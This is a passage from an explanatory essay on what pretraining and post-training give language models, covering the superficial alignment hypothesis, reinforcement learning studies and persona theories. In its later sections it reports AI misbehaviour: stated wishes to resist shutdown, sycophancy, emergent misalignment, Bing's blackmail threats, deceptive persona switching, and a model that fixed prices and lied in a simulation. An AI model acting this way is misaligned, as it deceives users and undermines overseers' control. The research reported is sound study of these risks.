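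Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, 58 per cent against Google's Bard, and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 per cent of cases.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a smaller test. None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation, and the model failed on 15 of its 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the team added 30 conversations to the examples and trained the model again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a system to converse from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

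But most of the prompts asked for things like advice, recipes and stories, and the workers judged which answer they liked better, so the results are weak evidence about difficult reasoning.

### How few tokens tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked directly at what post-training changes. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 77.7 per cent of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "However" and the openings of refusals, and were more common near the start of an answer.

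The method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model wrote. In a 200-token answer, 7.8 per cent is about 16 tokens, and a few of those can determine the rest. A base model will probably answer the question once the answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", but without those words it may just produce more questions.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same result without training. They wrote a 1,011-token prompt and put it before every question. The prompt described a helpful assistant and gave three examples of well-structured answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5.

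| Base model | Average with the prompt | Average of its tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a simple template and no examples, the smaller Llama 2 scored only 2.90. Tuning sometimes removed knowledge. For example, the prompted Mistral model correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, but the tuned version answered that it had not. The open models were still weak at code and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues accept that these subjects may require training.

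### Style is quick to learn and reasoning is slower

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, the first copy got 14.7 per cent right and the second 46.5 per cent. But GPT-4o rated the LIMA copy's answers better 84.4 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem for the earlier studies, which both relied on judgments of this kind.

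Accuracy on mathematics, code and multi-step questions rose as a power law in the number of training examples. Formatting mistakes almost stopped declining after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall. Training on reasoning also helped the models use new information. The team wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's pretraining and supplied the relevant facts in the prompt. On questions that required a further reasoning step, the base model got 34 per cent right, and a copy already trained on multi-step questions got 71 per cent.

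These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance, but they don't show where the ability came from. A few thousand worked problems are still a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data, and the models that started out better at a task stayed better after training. Pretraining may have supplied most of the parts of the skill, and the examples may have taught the model to combine them reliably.

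### Counting the information that adaptation adds

Part of the disagreement is that nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest measuring it in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

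The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which add to its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model. No general method can find the shortest program, so the team built many and recorded the best score at each length. The length of any program that works is an upper limit on the shortest possible length. To keep the programs short, the team compressed the prompts and examples with arithmetic coding, using the model itself as the predictor.

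On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2 per cent. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

Reaching a model's best score took a much longer program. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After full post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

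Judging by their own figures, post-training seems to have done more than that. The highest score they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3 was 58.4 per cent, while the post-trained version reached 82.8. A better program for the pretrained model may exist. The comparison is also uneven, because the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data.

### Success over many tries

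Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the hypothesis, because no one shows the model how to solve the problem. In the usual version, the model writes several answers, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

To find out whether such training adds abilities, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

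pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on only 2 per cent of tries, a single attempt will very likely fail. Over 256 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent.

Training can make a model better when it gets one try at each problem but worse when it gets many. For example, training might raise a base model's success rate from 20 to 90 per cent on one problem and lower it from 2 per cent to zero on another.

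| | Average with one try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | almost 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. With one try per problem, the trained versions did better on every test, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 tries than the trained version. When the team ran the training themselves, accuracy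 with one try on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while success within 256 tries steadily fell.

On the 2024 problems of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a base model solved almost every problem that its further-trained version solved. In a check of only two problems, the base model also gave high probabilities to the further-trained version's solutions, which suggests it could easily have produced them.

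A likely reason is that, in this training, a model can learn from a success only after it has produced one. If it makes eight attempts at a problem, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one earns a reward. When the chance of success per attempt is 1 in 10,000, the chance of any reward is below 0.1 per cent, so the model will almost never learn from that problem directly.

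Distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, gave a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base version at every number of tries. Distillation here is also next-token prediction on text that shows the steps, so the result fits Malach's theorem and means that prediction can add abilities after pretraining too.

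### Better answers from an unchanged model

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should have some of the same effect. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes likely answers much more likely.

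Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time, which can favour a different answer. Suppose an answer can start in two ways. Start A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer. Start B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three answers, each with a probability of 0.2. If a lower temperature raises the probabilities of the starts to the fourth power, B is chosen 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling instead raises the probabilities of the complete answers to the fourth power, which gives 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so A is chosen 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one very likely answer over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

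A program can't list every possible answer, so it approximates the result as follows:

1. It generates the next 192 tokens in the ordinary way, at a low temperature.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and writes a new version of everything after it.
3. It keeps the old version or the new one at random, with odds that depend mainly on how probable the model makes each of them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times before it goes on to the next 192 tokens.

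Nothing in the procedure checks whether an answer is right. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Python problems | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

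In mathematics, reinforcement learning improved the score by 28.9 points over ordinary sampling from the base model. Lowering the base model's sampling temperature alone achieved two-thirds of that gain, and power sampling achieved 87 per cent. Any study that compares a trained model with a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 will therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of training.

Karan and Du's largest gain over reinforcement learning is less impressive because it came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model. Reinforcement learning had also lowered that model's score on the Python problems from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent. Power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

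Power sampling seems to fail on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2025 problems, power sampling got 13.75 per cent right, compared with 13.33 per cent for taking the most likely token each time. On the 2022 to 2024 problems, it got 10 per cent, compared with 11.11 per cent. It also made the model more likely to repeat itself or stop without an answer. The test covers only one small model and 120 problems, but it suggests that raising the probability of likely answers helps only when those answers are good.

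### What reinforcement learning may add

The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes reinforcement learning's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". Similarly, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) find in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few clustered points where the model is very uncertain about the next token. If the outcome of a proof depends on a handful of choices, a model could gain a lot from training that leaves 95 per cent of its tokens unchanged. Counting changed tokens, as Lin and colleagues did, can't measure how much the model gained.

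Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. After prolonged reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, their model solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. That starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, not to one that has only been pretrained. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

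The two sides may both be right about their own experiments. A model can't learn from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may raise its success rate on a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred, and then it can learn from the harder one directly. This is more likely to happen during long training on a wide range of problems than during short training on a fixed set.

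The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one also matters less for long tasks. If errors compound as in LeCun's calculation, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 13 per cent of the time. Only the second model can do the task in practice, although it has learned no new kind of step. An AI agent that works for hours on a piece of software is in a similar position, though it can usually correct some of its mistakes. Post-training may therefore be the main reason such agents work, even if the base model could already do every single step.

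### When "latent" stops meaning anything

An ability is latent if a base model has it but shows it only with the right prompt, sampling or light further training. This definition needs a limit on how many prompts and samples can be tried and how much training is allowed, because otherwise every model would count as having every ability. Yue and colleagues note that even random sampling of tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the untrained networks Lewandowski's team programmed could already do algebra.

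However, checking many attempts against the answer key can turn up the right answer even if the model can't solve the problem. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is about 10 bits of information. Choosing the correct one of 1,024 attempts also takes up to 10 bits, and with pass@k the answer key supplies those bits. A program that guessed at random would have a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right number within 256 tries and a 64 per cent chance within 1,024.

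Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Among GSM8K problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5 per cent of tries, 24 out of 25 had at least one sound chain of thought. On the AIME, 5 out of 6 did, excluding one unclear case. A correct solution several hundred tokens long contains far more information than anyone can supply by picking one attempt out of a thousand, so most of that information must have come from the model. But the model could not identify which attempt was right, and a user without an answer key would usually have received a wrong one.

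The bit-counting approach handles part of this problem, since a prompt that contained the answers would have to be longer, but it doesn't count the search that found the prompt. Someone who tried a million prompts on the test itself and kept the best could add up to 20 bits of information about the answers without making the prompt any longer. It helps to choose the method before looking at the test problems and to apply it to an untrained network as well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the second check. Their best result on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent with an untrained copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, compared with 67.6 per cent with the pretrained one. School mathematics was therefore latent in the pretrained model in a meaningful sense. The case is much weaker for a competition problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries and can't recognize as solved.

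### Base models that have read chatbots

All of these comparisons depend on the base model having learned only from ordinary text, which is often not true of recent models. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and any later web crawl will include some of them. Developers also deliberately add instructions, worked solutions and synthetic text, often late in pretraining. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 describes using earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to generate some of the pretraining data, particularly for mathematics and code.

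Much of the evidence about reinforcement learning comes from Qwen models. Yue and colleagues found that the Qwen base model sometimes wrote long solutions in which it went back over its own work, and they took this as a sign of strong reasoning before any reinforcement learning. But the model may have learned such habits from the output of other models that had already been through post-training. In that case, the ability would still come from next-token prediction, but on text whose quality came partly from post-training, which the experiment was meant to exclude.

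For code and for problems with images, Yue and colleagues started from tuned models rather than base models, because reinforcement learning worked poorly on untuned ones. One of their coding models started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Those comparisons measure what another round of reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already been post-trained.

Older models are less affected by chatbot text in their training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before modern chatbots existed, and the LLaMA model behind LIMA used mostly text from before ChatGPT. But LLaMA's corpus included Stack Exchange, where millions of people had asked questions and received careful answers. LIMA's small set of examples drew on the same site, so the model's pretraining data already contained part of their format.

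Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced the problem in most of their experiments by using copies of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 from the end of the first stage of training, before the developers changed the mix of data. A model like talkie, trained on text from before 1931, would be an even cleaner starting point. Researchers could give it the same reinforcement learning as a modern base model of the same size and compare how many tries each needs before and after. If talkie gained much less, some of what now looks like latent reasoning in base models came from chatbot output and worked solutions in their training data.

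## Characters with goals in pretrained models

People write to sell a car, win an argument or get a job, and their goals affect the words they choose. A model that can infer who is writing and what they want will therefore predict the next token better than one that can't. The writer's goals are a hidden state behind the text, much like the hidden states in Shai and colleagues' experiments, except that nobody could list all the possible writers.

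### A continuation that depends on a motive

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a story that the base model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. David has secretly wanted the same job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that former colleagues in stories like this write a lukewarm reference 16 per cent of the time overall, but 70 per cent of the time when they want the job themselves. In the stories about rivals, a model that ignores the motive gives "lukewarm" a probability of 0.16, and its average loss on the outcome is

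−(0.7 × log₂ 0.16 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.84) ≈ 1.93 bits

A model that takes David's motive into account gives it a probability of 0.7 and has an average loss of 0.88 bits, so inferring what he wants lowers the loss by about 1 bit per story. If Linda had instead once saved David's career, a good model would predict a warm reference, even though her request would be the same.

### Inferring the author

Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what the models generate. He tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions written by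 a single author, and no article identifies its author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles.

If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an author of the third type draws from A half the time. After one proposition from A, the odds are 2 to 1 that the author believes only A. Each further proposition from A doubles the odds, so after five they are 32 to 1. An ideal reader who had seen five propositions would identify the author's type in 97.9 per cent of articles, and would be wrong only when an author of the third type drew all five from the same set.

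A probe of the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type 98 per cent of the time, so the network seems to have extracted almost all the available evidence. When Andreas started the network from its average internal state for A-type articles, 89 per cent of what it generated was A-type. But its output contradicted itself from one article to the next. He concluded that the network as a whole was not an agent with beliefs, although it could imitate authors who had them.

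Andreas also collected evidence from real text, including a 2017 experiment in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single number in the network's internal state came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether ratings were good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing that number at a high value made the network generate favourable reviews, while a low value produced hostile ones.

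Another case comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are false. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of a language model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent. Andreas interprets this as the model taking up an author's goal of telling the truth. But the Professor Smith prompt also contained examples of true answers, so the model may partly have matched their accuracy without representing anyone's goal.

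### Simulators and role play

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus drew a more general conclusion in the essay *Simulators*. As Astral Codex Ten explains, earlier writers on AI safety had argued about three designs: agents that pursue a goal unaided, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. In janus's view, GPT is none of these. The essay compares a trained predictor, which it calls a "simulator", to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike and don't share anyone's aims. It calls the characters and other things the predictor generates "simulacra". A predictor that produces a cunning villain will just as readily produce the blunder that ruins the villain's plan, if that is how such stories usually go. Better prediction also need not make the characters more goal-directed, because a good predictor must also predict foolish people and things without goals,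 such as the weather.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described chatbots in similar terms. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by giving it the opening of a script that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The model then continues the assistant's part. The model is more like an improvising actor than one who has studied a role, because it has a range of characters that fit the conversation so far rather than one fixed in advance.

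Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions and finally asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which shows that it had not chosen one at the start. Its character is not fixed at the start either, which is why a user can gradually steer it into a part that its developers never intended. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and declared its love for others. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to familiar plots in the training text, such as the love triangle and the rogue AI.

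nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, examined the assistant character itself. When developers first asked base models to write the lines of a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text held no record of how one behaves. The developers specified a few traits and the models had to make up the rest, later with the help of what people had written about earlier chatbots. In replies to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist added that developers are always writing a character, whether or not they think of their work that way.

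Marks and colleagues at Anthropic combine these ideas in their persona selection model. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what kind of person the Assistant is.

### Whether anything else has goals

These writers mostly agree that a base model's characters can have goals but the model itself doesn't, leaving aside whether it aims at low prediction loss. Shanahan and colleagues take the strongest position, that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". In their view, a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has found another role, not its true self.

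Post-trained models divide opinion more. Marks and colleagues don't commit themselves, and set out several possibilities.

| View | Where goals come from | Does knowing the Assistant's character suffice to predict the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | Yes |
| Actor | Another humanlike character who plays the Assistant | Not if the actor departs from the role |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears, perhaps one of corruption | No |
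| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | Not always |
| Shoggoth (a fictional monster) | The network itself, which only wears the Assistant as a mask | No |

The router, which switches between characters, is the least familiar of these. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though neither character lied.

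Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. One was a probability puzzle, a kind of task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to favour, and the other was writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message ended just before the result of the toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the result that selected the puzzle 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. The team found the same preference across 50 variants, but the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

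The base model therefore showed no preference about which task came up. Post-training introduced one, and it appeared in the user's words, where the Assistant wasn't speaking. A goal in the network itself would explain this, but so would a tendency to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would want, or a general tendency for the Assistant's traits to carry over to other characters. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. This fits the shoggoth view less well, because a network with its own agenda should presumably pursue it there too.

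With more post-training, language models may develop goals that don't come from characters in text. AlphaZero learned to win at chess by reinforcement learning without any human games, so its pursuit of victory can't have come from such a character. Marks and colleagues expect that very large amounts of reinforcement learning would give language models more opportunity to develop goals in this way. They have the impression that the persona account predicted behaviour no worse after the large increase in post-training during 2025, but they haven't reported a measurement.

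### Stated goals in base models

The best-known evidence about the goals that models state comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They used language models to write thousands of test questions, including some about whether the respondent would object to being shut down. Larger models more often chose answers that expressed a wish to preserve their goals or acquire resources. Training on human preferences strengthened the stated wish to avoid shutdown, but models without that training also expressed it.

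The study also measured sycophancy, the tendency to repeat users' opinions back to them. Each question began with a user's self-description, and larger models tended to pick the answer that user would like. Preference training made little difference, which suggested that next-token prediction alone had produced the tendency.

In 2023 nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on the sycophancy questions and found almost no sycophancy at any size, although some of the company's post-trained models did show it. So pretraining a large model doesn't always produce sycophancy. Neither company has published its pretraining data, so outsiders can't tell whether the text, the exact prompts or something else caused the difference.

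If the persona accounts are right, such results would vary because a base model completing a questionnaire has to predict who is answering it. If the prompt and the training text point to an AI from a film, the model will probably answer that it would resist shutdown, and if they point to a polite office assistant, it will probably answer that it wouldn't mind. The questionnaire measures which character the model predicts under that prompt, and another prompt could produce a different one.

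### Goals pursued over many steps

A model can state a goal without pursuing it. A system pursues a goal if it chooses steps that bring about some result and changes them when something gets in the way. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private reasoning passage for Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model, with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard aim of a runaway AI in stories, but the rest of its answer was ordinary, harmless help.

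Chess provides the clearest evidence that a model trained only on prediction can pursue a goal. Karvonen's model learned only to predict game records, yet it won most of its games against a weak opponent. To win, a player has to make dozens of moves while the opponent interferes with their plans.

However, winning at chess is an easy goal to keep, because almost every player in the corpus has it and the position on the board supplies most of what the model needs to choose the next move. Writers on the web want different things, and a document may change speaker or subject at any point. This variety lets a base model take up almost any goal, but it also makes the model likely to drop a goal it has taken up.

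In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler wrote that base models have only weak tendencies toward any particular persona, and that in his experience base GPT-4 rapidly drifts away from whichever one it starts with. This is one user's impression, not an experiment, but the effect could be large. If, for illustration, a character had a 95 per cent chance of persisting through each page, it would last 100 pages less than 1 per cent of the time, so it would seldom finish a long project even though it could easily state an ambition.

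Andreas thought in 2022 that language models also lacked other things an agent needs, such as long-term memory and a way to solve planning problems. Some of these gaps have narrowed, because current models accept much longer prompts and programs can save notes for them. A controlled test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same tools, sample transcripts and long task. It would record how often each finished, and whether the base model failed because it made mistakes or because it began producing a different kind of document. None of the studies discussed here ran such a test, so the evidence for sustained goals in base models comes mainly from games.

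### How training changes the character

If a model infers its character from text, a little training on one kind of behaviour could change that character in many other ways. Betley and colleagues (2025) found such an effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained a chatbot to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the chatbot then said it wanted to harm people or take over the world.

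Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would give such answers. Suppose that before training, a malicious author is a million times less likely than a helpful one, and that the malicious author is ten times as likely to give an insecure answer nobody asked for. Six such answers multiply the odds by 10⁶, which makes the two authors equally likely. If the user had asked for insecure code, a helpful author would write it too, so the answers would not change the odds. Experiments agree with this prediction, since a model trained on the same flawed code, but with prompts that requested it, did not become broadly misaligned.

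Training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to answer that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century. A model would give this answer if it had inferred from the bird names that the author was Victorian. The theory that narrow training merely weakens a chatbot's safety habits can't explain it.

Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features became more active after the training that caused the misalignment. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.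 The training had apparently brought out a kind of character that the model could already represent.

Lu and colleagues (2025) similarly found a single direction in a chatbot's activations that tracks how much it behaves like an ordinary AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base model, where it appears to represent helpful human professionals. Emotional conversations can push a chatbot away from the assistant end of this direction, so post-training reduces but does not eliminate the drift that Drexler noticed.

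These findings favour selection over invention, but researchers may find it easier to recognize features that a model carries over from pretraining than ones it learns later. Post-trained models have some features of their own, such as ones related to refusing requests. In one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the total, though a small share of features could still matter a great deal. The six-answer arithmetic also doesn't describe real training literally. Gradient descent changes weights without calculating odds, and Marks and colleagues themselves think it goes too far to treat all post-training as an update of this kind.

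### Pretraining on text about AI

A chatbot's developers tell it that it is an AI, so text about AI in its training data should affect the character it adopts. Berglund and colleagues (2023) showed that descriptions alone can shape how a model behaves. They trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When later told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

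Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the effect at the pretraining stage. For some models, they increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly, and for others, the share that described AI systems behaving well. They then post-trained the models. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistants from the first group behaved worse and those from the second behaved better. So post-training didn't erase what the models had learned about AI in pretraining.

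The experiment supports one of the more disputed claims in nostalgebraist's *the void*, that people help create dangerous AI by writing about it. But the researchers deliberately increased the amount of such text, so we can't tell from their result how much the usual amount on the web matters. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had agreed with almost everything in the essay except the idea that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

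A reader of *the void* argued that post-training may not override what a model has read, because many different characters would behave well throughout training, including deceptive ones who only pretend to be helpful. Post-training can't select among them when they all give the same good answers, so what the model has read about AI could determine which one it adopts. The reasoning is sound, but no experiment on this question has shown a model adopting a deceptive character that went undetected through training.

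Developers can also use the effect on purpose. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, especially systems with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with shutdown.

### Characters that act

The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison (2025) quotes, called language models "intelligence without agency" and described their output as a voice that comes from no one. On this view, however convincingly a character that a model writes talks about its plans, it is no more an agent than Hamlet, who wants revenge but acts only within the play.

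That is a good reply to anyone who takes a character's confession of secret goals as proof that the network has them. It works less well when a program acts on what the character writes. If the character writes a command to send an email and the program executes it, a real person receives the email. Shanahan and colleagues concede that with such tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look "a little moot". Drexler went further in his reassessment and wrote that language models can role-play as "(and hence become)" AI systems that pursue bounded goals.

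Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximize its profits. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Its competitors and suppliers would have lost the same amount of money whether the goal belonged to the network or only to a character. They could also have predicted its behavior better by asking what a ruthless manager would do than by thinking about next-token probabilities.

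Edwards's objection still has some force when a character's goals need to persist. A character with no record of its intentions is like the chatbot in twenty questions, which hasn't chosen an object until it has to name one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily change this by letting the chatbot write the object down where the player can't see it. Every later answer then has to fit the note. An AI agent can record a goal in the same way by keeping a file of its plans. Each time the program loads the file, the most likely continuation is the next step of the plan.

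## Whether a base model aims at low prediction loss

A base model can write characters who want things, and the network that writes them might also have an aim of its own. The obvious candidate is low prediction loss, because pretraining adjusts every weight to reduce it. But people who say that a language model "wants" to predict the next token may mean any of these claims:

- Training selected the model's weights for low loss.
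- The model computes accurate predictions.
- The model chooses its outputs in order to make future text easier to predict.

Pretraining selects for low loss, and measurements on new text confirm that the model's predictions are fairly accurate. The claim that the model aims at low loss goes further, because it attributes a drive to the model. A weather service may hire a forecaster for her good record, and she may keep predicting rain accurately, but it doesn't follow that she would seed the clouds to make her forecasts come true.

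A model that aimed at low prediction loss could cause trouble once people used its output. It might steer conversations toward clichés, which are easy to predict, or predict a bank failure because the prediction would frighten depositors into causing one.

### Where such an aim could come from

Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that a network can learn an objective different from the one used to train it. Training adjusts the network according to its outputs on the training data, regardless of how it produces them. The network may produce them by search, comparing possible outputs by an internal criterion called a learned objective. This objective only has to give good results during training. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, yet many use contraception.

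The argument leaves open the possibility that a language model searches for outputs with a low loss, either on the next token or on all the text still to come. The model might instead search using an unrelated criterion that happens to give the same predictions, or it might not search at all. An induction head, for example, lowers the loss by copying a token without comparing alternatives. Only an objective that covers future text would favor steering that text.

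Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored the problem in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a company whose machine can predict almost anything. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would need a way to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to be more like past observations, and may never settle on a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist compares it to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing the events they have bet on. Demski didn't mean any of the characters to be entirely right. Much of their disagreement depends on how the machine learns, and that part has a mathematical answer.

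### A forecast that changes its own outcome

The prediction loss rewards a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities, as long as the forecaster can't affect the event. Scoring methods with this property are called proper scoring rules, and their theory usually assumes that forecasts don't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

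Many forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, the event's actual chance becomes

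f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

If a forecaster announces probability p, and the event then happens with probability 0.3 + 0.6p, a forecast of 0.5 makes it happen 60 per cent of the time. If she refits her forecast and announces 0.6, it happens 66 per cent of the time. Each refit removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.75, where the forecast matches the event's frequency, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because refitting it to the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

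It doesn't have the lowest loss, however. The average loss for an announcement p is

L(p) = −f(p) × log p − (1 − f(p)) × log(1 − p)

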